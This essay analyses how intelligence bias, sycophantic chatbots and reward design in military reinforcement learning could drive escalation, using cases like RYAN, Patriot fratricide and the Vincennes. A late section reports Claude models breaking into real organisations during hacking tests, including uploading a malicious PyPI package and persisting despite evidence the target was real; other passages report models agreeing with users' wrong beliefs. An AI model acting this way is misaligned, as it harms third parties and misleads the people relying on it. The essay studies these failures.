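Expectations can distort intelligence before any software processes it. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, told a major agency conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then made looking for signs of such an attack their first priority. The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) reconstructed the programme's history from secret sources in a 1990 review, *The Soviet "War Scare"*.

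Officers abroad had to report on NATO war plans and mobilisation, the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and the movement of fine jewellery and rare paintings. The published requirements list signs of preparation for war but no signs that would count against an attack. A long enough list of warning signs will usually produce something, even in peacetime. Suppose it has 20 signs, each with an independent 10% chance of appearing in an ordinary peaceful month. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, so Moscow would receive new apparent evidence of an attack in almost nine months out of ten even if nobody was planning one.

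The officers' scepticism did not correct this. According to Jones in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, they had to send in alarming information even when they doubted it. An officer in London might see no threat in lights burning late in a ministry, but headquarters received the report without the officer's doubts.

RYAN also used a computer model that the KGB had developed in the 1970s. It combined about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. The model fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power against it. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45.

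That number measured relative strength and contained no information about whether Washington meant to attack. It was alarming because the KGB assumed that the United States might strike if it ever gained decisive superiority. Anyone who shared that assumption could take a falling score as a warning of war, although the model had never tested it. PFIAB suspected that the top leaders in Moscow gave the score extra weight because almost all of them had trained as engineers. If so, they showed automation bias as well as confirmation bias, decades before language models existed.

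The board could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, and the model apparently had no link to military plans. The National Security Archive (2015), which fought for 12 years to get the review released, treats it as evidence that the war scare was real, but acknowledges that policymakers and historians disagree fiercely.

American analysts made a similar mistake, but theirs made a threat look smaller. Two intelligence estimates in 1984 concluded that Soviet talk of war was propaganda, and PFIAB found that the analysts had defended this view by explaining away facts that didn't fit. The board thought this error could be dangerous too. If Soviet leaders really feared an attack and Washington wrongly believed they didn't, an American exercise might frighten them into acting, which would be inadvertent escalation.

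### Labelling the data

An image-recognition program learns from pictures that people have labelled. If the labellers expect to see missile launchers, they may label unclear images of trucks as launchers, and the program will learn to do the same. An analyst with the same expectation may then mistake the program's output for independent confirmation. This argument is based on how such programs learn, and outsiders cannot check it against the labels in military datasets.

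Labels can also be less accurate in regions the program wasn't trained on. Nicholas Clark, a statistician and former special operations intelligence officer, describes in CTC Sentinel (2025) a program that predicted the positions of buildings and road junctions from satellite images. When he and his colleagues trained it on European data, it performed very poorly in North Africa. A user who saw only the marked-up image would not know where the training data came from. Clark also reports pressure from command teams, who asked intelligence staff to adjust data to fit conclusions the teams had already reached.

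Crews who have learned to trust a machine can fire on friendly aircraft when it misclassifies them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, batteries of the Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar) and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

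That training made sense for the war the designers expected, in which missiles would arrive in large numbers. In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken just one sortie in a thousand for a missile, operators would have seen 41 false missiles and nine real ones. Friendly aircraft would have made up 82% of the "missiles" on their screens, even though the software had classified 99.9% of flights correctly. An operator who knew only the 99.9% figure would have had good reason to trust the software.

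Other safeguards also failed. The radio system that distinguishes friend from foe worked very poorly, and batteries had weak links to other radars and sometimes to their own headquarters. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), which covers an Army briefing that recommended manual operation, reports that the Army already knew about the identification problem from exercises. The deaths can't be blamed on automation bias alone, because the crews had little else to check the screen against. Trust in the software also had benefits. Patriots intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles, and a crew that stopped to question every classification might have missed some.

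### Putting the question to a language model

The wording of a question can decide much of the answer. An officer looking at the trucks by the strait could ask a language model what the trucks are doing, or ask what evidence suggests that they are preparing to fire on ships. People seem to drift towards the second kind. Leung and Urminsky found in 2025 that people searching for information often use terms that match what they already suspect, such as "caffeine health risks" rather than the neutral "caffeine health effects". *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that these people didn't notice their searches were slanted.

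The answer can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, lets us calculate by how much. It expresses belief as odds, so a 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is 4 to 1. Each report multiplies the odds by a factor equal to how many times more likely the report is if the threat is real than if it isn't.

Suppose the file on the trucks holds 20 reports. Ten are each twice as likely if an attack is coming as if the trucks are on an exercise, and the other ten favour an exercise by the same factor, so the whole file leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Asked for signs of an attack, the model picks out five real reports that favour one. An officer who takes these five as a fair sample of the file will double the odds five times, reaching 32 to 1, or a 97% probability of an attack.

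Sycophancy adds to this problem. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Batista and Griffiths, told models from seven families what a user believed the answer to be. When the belief was wrong, the models agreed with it 64% of the time on average, ranging from 47% to 95% across families. Newer models may do better, but a military user can't assume so without testing the model it uses.

Batista and Griffiths, both at Princeton, studied how a sycophantic chatbot affects the person using it. They start with a user who has no confirmation bias and updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule. The user sees some evidence, forms a guess *h*\*, and tells the chatbot. A fair source would reply with new data *d* drawn from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws *d* from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the data expected if the guess were true. The user does not know this and treats the reply as independent evidence.

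Mathematically, the share of users who favour each explanation stays the same across many such users, because their own guesses determined the data they received. But each user keeps seeing examples that fit their guess and becomes more certain. If 100 officers see the same photograph, and 20 guess an attack and 80 an exercise, then after consulting the model about 20 will still believe in an attack and 80 in an exercise. They will all be more certain, although they have learned nothing new about the trucks.

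To test this, Batista and Griffiths gave 557 people a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Many guessed something like "increases by two", but the rule was that all three numbers were even. Over three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another set of numbers from a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The researchers varied how the chatbot chose these numbers.

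| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sets that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default behaviour, with no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who used the default chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, yet their confidence rose. The default chatbot had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. Another group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which numbers to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Flattery therefore doesn't seem necessary for the harm, and a model with a dry, professional tone could do as much damage if it selects examples that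 fit the user's guess.

The puzzle is very different from intelligence work. Participants earned $1.10 for about five minutes and had nothing at stake. Analysts also have training, colleagues and other sources. But they have stronger expectations than someone guessing a number rule, and evidence about an adversary's intentions is rarely as clear as a set of numbers.

Warning users about sycophancy may only partly protect them from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who suspect that their chatbot may be sycophantic and discount its replies. They form false beliefs less often when the chatbot makes up agreeable falsehoods, because they can notice that its answers follow their own messages, but sycophancy still misleads some of them. Real officers could do better or worse than these simulated users.

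### Reading the answer

Suppose an officer thinks an attack is as likely as not, and receives two equally strong reports that point in opposite directions. The first is of radio traffic from the coast, which is five times as likely if an attack is coming, so it should multiply the odds of an attack by 5. The second is a photograph of the crews unloading tents, which is five times as likely if no attack is coming, so it should multiply the odds by 1/5. Together, the reports should leave the odds at 1 to 1.

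Now suppose the officer expects an attack and finds sensible reasons to doubt the photograph. The tents might be a deception, or the picture might be old. The officer therefore treats it as only slightly reassuring, with a factor of 1/1.25. The odds become 5 ÷ 1.25, or 4 to 1, and belief in an attack rises to 80%. A second pair of balanced reports, handled the same way, raises it to 94%. A colleague who expects an exercise could find sensible reasons to discount the radio traffic instead, and would drop to 20% after the same first pair.

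Automation bias makes people even less likely to question a report that confirms what they already believe if the report comes from software. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, describes research from the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender". People who used language models spent less and less effort checking the results, and sometimes relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong.

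The 1988 shootdown of an Iranian airliner is the best-documented military example of people misreading correct data from a machine. On 3 July the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military aircraft. The cruiser shot it down minutes later. All 290 people aboard died, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

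The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one around the Fourth of July, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. The crew first labeled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". Then the sailor in charge of identification picked up a military radio code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, although the airliner was sending only a civilian code. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The sailor had aimed the equipment at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.

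From then on, most of the control room believed they were watching an F-14. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard. Shortly before the launch, the crewman who relayed tracking information began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, but the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing past 12,000 feet. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing a gun battle.

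The inquiry, which Navy medical specialists advised, proposed that after hearing about the military code, the crewman had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. It called this "scenario fulfillment". The inquiry also said he might have misread his display, confusing the aircraft's range with its altitude. Nobody can establish afterwards which explanation is correct, so confirmation bias is plausible here but unproven.

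Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the errors had changed the outcome. An unidentified aircraft was closing on the ship and ignoring its radio warnings, and he thought Rogers would probably have had to fire anyway. Some evidence counts against this view. The captain of a nearby American frigate, the *Sides*, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, and two of his crew later recalled identifying it as a civil flight. His decision was easier, since the airliner was not heading straight for his ship. But the inquiry also thought that Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied only on the data from his own ship's combat system.

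More trust in the machine could therefore have saved the airliner. But the crew did too readily accept the one piece of machine output that fitted their fears, the stray military code, and they overlooked the altitude, which didn't fit. The ship's large screens made the altitude easier to overlook because they did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

Three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending. Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. If they had only heard it over the ship's internal radio, the captain had only one independent report, though he appeared to have four.

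### When a conclusion comes back as evidence

AI makes this kind of repetition easy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a state is preparing an attack, so the odds are 1 to 99. An informant then sends a report that is ten times more likely if the state is preparing an attack than if it isn't. The report raises the odds to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%. That justifies a closer look, but the state is still probably not preparing an attack.

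A language model now uses the report in a daily summary, an assessment of the other state's intentions and a warning for the fleet. A commander reads all three and treats them as independent findings. Each seems to multiply the odds by ten, so the odds appear to reach 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. The actual probability is still 9%, because all three rely on the same informant.

Out of 10,000 similar weeks, an attack is coming in 100. The informant reports one in 80 of those weeks, and also in 792 (8%) of the 9,900 peaceful weeks. Three independent informants would all raise a false alarm together in only about five peaceful weeks, so their agreement would be strong evidence of an attack. Three summaries of one informant's report would repeat the false alarm in all 792, so their agreement is no more evidence than the original report.

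Staff have always had to watch for one source turning up under several names. Language models make this harder because they write everything in a similar style. Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California, who co-wrote an Air Force Research Laboratory paper on the subject, told Defense One that this "washes away signals about who the author is". A reader who might once have recognised the same attaché behind two reports may now take them for separate sources. Clark also warns that language models don't routinely state how certain they are. They will give a percentage if asked, but the reader can't easily tell how accurate such percentages are. If staff save the summaries in a database that the model searches next time, its own output could come back as apparently new evidence, unless they keep each claim tied to its original source.

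The *Vincennes* affair shows how a false finding can spread after the event, even without AI. The ship reported that it had shot down an F-14, and the regional commander passed this on as a confirmed kill. He could not check the report because he had no live data link to the ship. The ship also reported that its target had been descending at 7,800 feet. Investigators later found that the airliner had passed that height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. The Pentagon's first public account still described the aircraft as diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Anyone in Washington who compared the ship's report, the commander's message and the public statement would have found that all three agreed.

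RYAN also had a feedback loop. Moscow asked its London office for signs of an attack, and the office supplied some. A senior KGB officer who defected in 1985 said that these reports reinforced fears in Moscow. Those fears then justified requests for more signs of an attack.

The effects of these biases can also multiply. The officer who discounted the photograph of the tents had reached odds of 4 to 1. If that officer asks a language model to assess the file, mentions suspecting an attack, and counts the model's agreement as a new report with a factor of 5, the odds become 20 to 1. The officer's belief has then risen from 50% to 95%, although the evidence should have left it at 50%.

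### Do people distrust machines just as often?

People often ignore machines, which is a serious objection to this argument. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for their own judgement despite evidence that an algorithm would do better. In 1983, Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a satellite warning of a missile attack, and he was right. If distrust is as common as excessive trust, the argument above may exaggerate how easily AI could lead commanders into a war.

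*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how advice from a human or an AI affects people's ability to identify aircraft. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, which might be right or wrong, and could change their answer. Some of the advisers were described as thoroughly tested and others as still in testing.

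Trust depended on how much people knew about AI. Participants with the least AI knowledge and experience changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people who knew a little more and dropped to 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as aversion to AI among novices, excessive trust among people who know just enough to feel confident, and better judgement among the experienced. Participants followed a well-tested human more than a well-tested AI, but they followed an AI still in testing more than a human still in training.

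These rates are an imperfect measure of automation bias. They include switches from a wrong answer to a correct suggestion, which are good uses of the machine, and participants who kept their answer may already have agreed with it. The upper end of the curve also rests on few people, since three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI knowledge and experience that reached 0.86. The participants were ordinary members of the public, which Horowitz and Kahn defend on the grounds that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to think differently. That is reasonable for a quick visual task, but less convincing for the work of an analyst who has spent ten years studying one navy.

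The objection does refute the idea that people will always follow a machine. But it would answer the worry about escalation only if mistaken trust and mistaken distrust cancelled out, and there is little reason to expect that. If half the officers in a force believed every alarm and the other half believed none, their average level of trust might look ideal, but half of all false alarms would still reach someone ready to act on them.

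The effect of algorithm aversion also depends on which outputs people distrust. Escalation is less likely when an officer doubts a system's alarms and more likely when the officer doubts its reassurances. Confirmation bias gives a reason to expect officers to doubt reassurances when their force is braced for an attack. The *Vincennes* crew trusted the code and overlooked the altitude within a few minutes. Horowitz and Kahn did not vary what their participants expected to see, so their experiment can't show how often people trust outputs that fit their expectations and distrust those that don't.

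An armed force could find this out by recording how often its staff accept false alarms and how often they reject correct all-clears. Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon was even monitoring how AI tools affected their users. A former senior official who had worked on AI for combat suggested that, given the rush to deploy the models, "maybe that hasn't been put in place".

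## How can a system trained to weigh costs and benefits come to favour escalation?

A system can recommend force even when it has identified every truck and aircraft correctly. It is trained to maximise a score, and if that score leaves out the harm of a wider war, attacking may score higher than waiting. This argument rests mostly on theory and games. Researchers have seen learning systems act recklessly or too aggressively in simulations, but nobody has traced a real war to such a system.

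### How a score becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning usually starts with a program that acts almost at random. Training adjusts the program's policy, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) describes training a program to plan air strikes in a wargame simulator. In each round the program proposes plans for 200 missions, and the simulator flies them and returns a score for each. A separate network predicts each mission's score. The algorithm then makes plans that beat the prediction more likely in similar situations, and plans that fall short less likely. After 8,000 missions, the plans that scored well have become common, although nobody has told the program to attack or to hold back.

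Many military problems involve a chain of decisions, so the algorithm has to add up rewards over time. Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, a paper on a prototype planning tool from the US Army Cyber Institute, gives the standard formula. The total that the system tries to maximise from step *t* onwards is

*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + *γr*ₜ₊₁ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₂ + *γ*³*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

where *r* is the reward at each step and *γ* is the discount factor. A reward *k* steps away therefore counts for *γ*ᵏ of its face value.

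An attack might earn a system 10 points now but carry a 5% chance of losing 1,000 points thirty steps later, when the enemy retaliates. The expected loss is 50 points, five times the gain. The system will still favour attacking if discounting reduces that expected loss to less than 10 points.

| Discount factor | What the expected loss counts as now | Net value of attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | +7.9 |
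| 0.95 | 10.7 | −0.7 |
| 0.99 | 37.0 | −27.0 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 50 | −40 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 the system attacks, and with 0.99 it refrains, even though the enemy and the risk are the same. Designers often choose the discount factor for technical reasons, since a lower one makes training more stable, and they may not think of it as a decision about whether to attack.

The same discount factor can make one system far-sighted and another short-sighted, depending on the length of a step. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated fighter pilot, built at Lockheed Martin, that used a factor of 0.99. The parts of the program that flew the aircraft made 50 decisions a second. At that rate, a loss one second away keeps about 60% of its weight, and a loss ten seconds away keeps less than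 1%. That may be fine for steering, but a loss an hour away would keep half its weight only if the factor were about 0.999996.

Even a well-chosen penalty works only if the loss it penalises occurs in training. If an attack leads to a wider war once in 10,000 times, there is a 45% chance that 8,000 simulated attacks will include no such war. The program would then treat the attack as carrying no risk of a wider war, however large a penalty the designer had written into the score.

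### Costs missing from the score

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16s, which the organisers describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). The winning AI, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity, it flew straight at its opponents with its gun firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, human pilots are normally not allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. These rules prevent accidents, but they also reflect a danger in real combat, where a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

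The simulator's score counted only damage to the opponent. Pope and colleagues explain that the damage an aircraft could do each second rose from zero at 3,000 feet from its opponent to its maximum at 500 feet. Lockheed's team, which came second, added other rewards to speed up learning. For two of the program's three flying styles, these rewards did not account for the angle of approach, and both styles learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Heron's reward may have differed, but a reward that does not penalize near-collisions gives a program no incentive to avoid them.

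The head-on gun attack was risky and it won the duel, but it was not escalation, because both aircraft were already fighting. The tactic would matter more if a similar program patrolled near another country's aircraft in peacetime, when a pilot who saw a fighter coming straight at him could take it for an attack.

The strike planner shows the same problem across a whole mission. Bagci and colleagues awarded up to 0.40 points for destroying targets and up to 0.35 for bringing crewed aircraft home, with small adjustments for fuel, timing, exposure to air defences and lost drones or decoys. They also set three limits: at least 90% of the crewed aircraft must survive, each survivor must return with at least 15% of its fuel, and none may enter closed airspace. The reward did not include the fuel and airspace limits. A program trained on the reward alone scored higher than all six programs trained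 with limits, but it broke at least one limit in 44% of its test missions.

Some of those violations may have been lost aircraft, which the reward did count. If so, the penalty was too small. Losing one of four crewed aircraft lowered the score by 0.0875 points, so a plan could offset the loss by destroying an extra 22% of the target value. The paper calls these weights "a modeling choice". None of the weights covers what the enemy does after the strike.

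Other military scores are even narrower. In *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming*, Black and Darken (2024) of the US Naval Postgraduate School use a simulation that scores kills, losses and the holding of urban areas. They hope eventually to build an AI adviser for military planners. Corbett's prototype trains a squad of about ten soldiers to destroy an enemy squad in a mock village. It gives 5 points for wiping out the enemy unit and 0.45 for each enemy killed, and deducts 0.50 for each friendly soldier killed. A squad that loses nine of its ten soldiers while killing all ten enemies therefore still scores 5 points. The prototype deducts nothing for dead villagers or for starting a fight that the rest of the army did not want.

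Yet in three of the five versions tested, including the standard one, Corbett's squad killed nobody and lost nobody. This may be because the points for moving towards the enemy could add up to 10 over a full run of 5,000 decisions, twice the reward for destroying the enemy unit. A flawed score can therefore produce too little force as well as too much. The danger of escalation arises when the score rewards damage but omits its consequences, as military scores often do because damage is easy to count.

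### When the simulation ends too early

Retaliation takes time, and a simulation may stop before it happens. If the simulation in the earlier example ended at step 20, the loss at step 30 would never happen, and the attack would be worth 10 points at any discount factor, even 1.

The AlphaDogfight simulations ended after 300 seconds at most. Bagci's missions end when the aircraft have landed or time runs out. Each mission involves only one decision, so the planner does no discounting, but it still gives no weight to anything that happens after the mission ends. A simulation of the German raid of 24 August 1940 that stopped when the bombers got home would have ended a day before the RAF bombed Berlin.

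Designers can run the simulation for longer, but this takes more computing time. Corbett allowed six hours for a result, since small units rarely have longer to plan, and training the standard version of a single squad took nearly four. The larger difficulty is that simulating the following week requires a model of how the enemy's government decides, whereas the flight home is mostly physics.

### Scoring war as a contest with one winner

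In a zero-sum game, such as chess or a duel between two fighters, one side's gain is the other's loss. DeMay's team rated its training pilots with Elo, the system that ranks chess players, which suits this kind of contest.

Unlike in a zero-sum game, both sides in a war can end up worse off, just as Schelling's two climbers, roped together above a chasm, can both fall. Suppose neither side loses anything if one's own side holds back, but one's own side loses 500 and the enemy 600 if it escalates. A score that subtracts one's own losses from the enemy's would give escalation +100. A win-or-lose score might count it as a victory, worth +1. Only a score based on one's own losses would give it −500.

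Zero-sum scoring also removes the value of compromise. A ceasefire that spares each side 50 losses leaves the difference between their losses unchanged, so a system trained on that difference is not rewarded for proposing one.

### Training against copies of itself

Self-play gives a learning system an endless supply of opponents. In the method DeMay and colleagues describe, the newest version of a program plays against older versions from a library. Once it wins often enough, a copy joins the library and training continues. The program can become very strong, but it trains only against strategies that earlier versions used.

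In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained a program to play Generals.io, an online game in which two players seize territory, build armies and try to capture each other's base. The program earned +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It first learned to imitate strong human players, then played against its own recent versions, after which it beat the purely imitative version in 68.8% of games. But it concentrated mostly on massing an army and attacking, and experienced players who defended well could hold it off. A likely reason is that few of its training opponents defended well enough to punish a reckless attack.

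Straka and Schmid corrected this with a shaped reward, meaning extra points along the way. They measured the program's advantage in land, troops and castles, and called the weighted total *φ*. Each move from a position *s* to a new position *s*′ then earned an additional

*γφ*(*s*′) − *φ*(*s*).

With a discount factor close to 1, a player whose advantage rises from 0.2 to 0.5 gains about 0.3 points, and loses them if the advantage falls back to 0.2. Because these gains and losses cancel out, the extra points help the program find the best strategies sooner without changing which strategies are best. The new version took fewer needless risks and beat the aggressive one in 71.9% of games.

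This is good evidence that self-play can produce too much aggression, and that designers who notice can reduce it. Reckless attacks in Generals.io lost games against good defenders. Better training can remove attacks that lose, but it would not remove attacks that win while causing harm the score doesn't count. The corrected program still tried to conquer its opponent every time, and the two-player game had no neutral countries and no way to make peace.

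Straka and Schmid noticed a related problem. When the training opponents sometimes moved at random, new versions concentrated on exploiting the resulting mistakes. By the same logic, a military system trained against a simulated enemy who often backed down would learn to apply pressure, and might do so against a real enemy who does not back down.

### Copying past players and human judges

Designers who distrust a hand-written score can let a system learn from people, but what it learns then depends on which examples they choose. To train a Generals.io program by imitation, Straka and Schmid kept 16,320 of 347,000 recorded games, under 5%. They dropped games longer than 500 turns, which often involved odd or poor play, and required at least one highly rated player. This filter made sense for a program that had to win, but a defence ministry that filtered its old wargames in the same way might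 throw out the long stalemates and negotiated endings, and with them many of the examples of restraint.

The remaining games could also be misleading. A system that imitated the Pentagon's wargames of the late 1990s would be imitating players who repeatedly lost control of the escalation and who knew that nobody would die.

Another approach is to ask people which of two plans they prefer, fit a score to their answers and train the system to maximise it. This can magnify a mild preference. If 60 out of 100 officers prefer a missile strike to a blockade, the strike gets a slightly higher score, and a system that picks the higher-scoring plan will recommend the strike every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, which weakens the effect. Researchers have suggested a similar cause for the escalation they see when language models play national leaders, but this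 is still a hypothesis.

Corbett proposes starting from the local commander's own plan. The program would treat this plan as an expert's example and look for improvements, which could save hours of random exploration. Corbett has not yet tested the idea. It could also reinforce confirmation bias, since a commander who already expected to attack might just receive a better plan of attack.

### When the target turned out to be real

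Some language models, which are also trained with reinforcement learning, have done harm outside a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

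In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model described the setting as a simulation throughout, despite clear evidence that it was real.

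Anthropic then reran the model from various points in the incident with stronger evidence that the target was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier part of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the target was real. Being in the middle of the task seems to have made the model favour interpretations of the evidence that allowed it to continue. Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, and the model's willingness to risk harm for the sake of the task as recklessness.

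Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it worked out that its target was real, but it kept going in most reruns.

These incidents are only indirect evidence about reward functions. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning. It appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as training went on, and adding exercises designed to teach better conduct reduced it. In a simulated replica of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. None of the models pursued a goal beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

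The incidents do show that a capable system can keep pursuing a task after its designers would have wanted it to stop. They also suggest a danger for armed forces that train systems in simulators. In 1979, NORAD's computers presented an exercise as a real attack. A planning agent with Mythos 5's fault could make the opposite error and treat a real confrontation as an exercise.

### Which military systems learn this way?

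Systems that learn to maximise a military score are mostly found in air-combat and wargaming research. Air combat is the most advanced area, and the programme that followed AlphaDogfight led to live flights with full-scale aircraft. Planning tools are less developed. Corbett concluded that reinforcement learning alone probably could not produce plans in the time a small unit has. In *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) arranged trained agents in a hierarchy of commanders and subordinates, but initial tests showed no improvement in performance.

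China has similar projects. In a paper for a NATO symposium, Black and Darken (2024) describe two of them. *AlphaWar* is a wargaming system inspired by a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II. *Mozi* is used by the Chinese military for training and education, and can also train AI agents. Black and Darken warn that success in games is hard to transfer to real operations, because games have fixed rules and far fewer possible situations. Researchers have also proposed using reinforcement learning to judge threats, as in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment* (2025).

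The systems that armed forces are known to use in operations, such as Project Maven, Gospel and Lavender, mainly classify or recommend. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project for planning across a theatre of war, uses language models. Their developers may have used reinforcement learning to make them more helpful, but that is different from training them to win battles. The routes to escalation described above therefore apply more to systems that laboratories are building than to those commanders have now.

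Classifiers also have this problem to some extent, because their designers must decide how bad each kind of error is. If a classifier loses 10 points in training for missing a missile launcher and 1 point for a false alarm, its best policy is to mark a truck as a launcher whenever the probability exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. Most of the marked trucks could then be ordinary trucks. That may be a good policy for directing analysts' attention but a terrible one for selecting missile targets.

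### Can designers put a price on escalation?

Designers can add a missing cost to a system's training, and this works well when a simulator can count that cost. When Bagci and colleagues trained their planner to choose only plans that had passed a risk check, its estimated rate of violations stayed within the permitted 5% in all five scenarios, though it scored lower than the unrestricted planner. The details of the limit mattered, since another version kept to its permitted average overall but broke the limits almost four times as often as allowed in one scenario. A military planner with a good average could likewise be safe on routine patrols but dangerous in a crisis.

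The enemy's response is much harder to quantify. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99, attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of the 1,000-point loss exceeds about 1.4%, so a designer would need to know whether the true figure was nearer 1% or 2%. Bagci and colleagues point out that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that a plan fails no more than 5% of the time. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 trials. No government has a record of 299 comparable crises, and past crises cannot be rerun. A simulator can generate thousands, but the enemy in them reacts as the designer assumed.

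The size of the loss is no easier to set. Somebody has to decide how many destroyed launchers would offset the harm of a wider war, which is a political judgement that cannot be derived from data.

A cautious designer could set a very large penalty for a wider war. If the penalty is 100,000 points, the system refrains from acting whenever the chance of a wider war exceeds about 1 in 7,400. But almost any military action might carry that much risk, including moving ships to protect an ally. If the penalty applies only to the system's own actions, the system will learn to do nothing, even when doing nothing makes an attack more likely. Bagci and colleagues describe this failure in their own field, where a planner that always stands down has a perfect safety record, and the record looks the same whether the planner failed to find an acceptable plan or none existed. Commanders would soon ignore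 such a system or ask for a lower penalty.

Human commanders have no better data, and they also put some implicit value on avoiding a wider war. That weakens the objection, since an imperfect value may still be better than none. But people have the advantage of being able to revise that value when circumstances change, for example after a message from the other government. A trained system applies the value its designers chose, perhaps months earlier, until somebody retrains or overrules it.

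Fixed limits avoid the need to assign a penalty, but someone must know in advance where the limits should be. Bagci's planner can use a map to check whether a route crosses closed airspace, but NATO's planners in 1995 could not have learned from a map that Serbian leaders would regard the use of a Tomahawk missile as a major escalation.

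## Do language models escalate when they play national leaders, and why?

Researchers have to test language models to learn how they approach war because, unlike the designers of an air-combat program, the models' developers don't write a score for winning battles. In these tests, the models lead imaginary countries. They often escalate, occasionally to all-out nuclear war, but how readily they do so depends heavily on the rules of the game and the wording of the instructions. All of this evidence comes from simulations, and specialists disagree about why the models escalate.

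### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated a world of eight fictional nations, with the same language model playing all eight. Some nations wanted to change the world order and others to keep it. The simulation ran for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation could send any number of messages and take up to three actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. A separate model then described the consequences. The researchers told the players that their actions would affect the real world, and did not mention a simulation.

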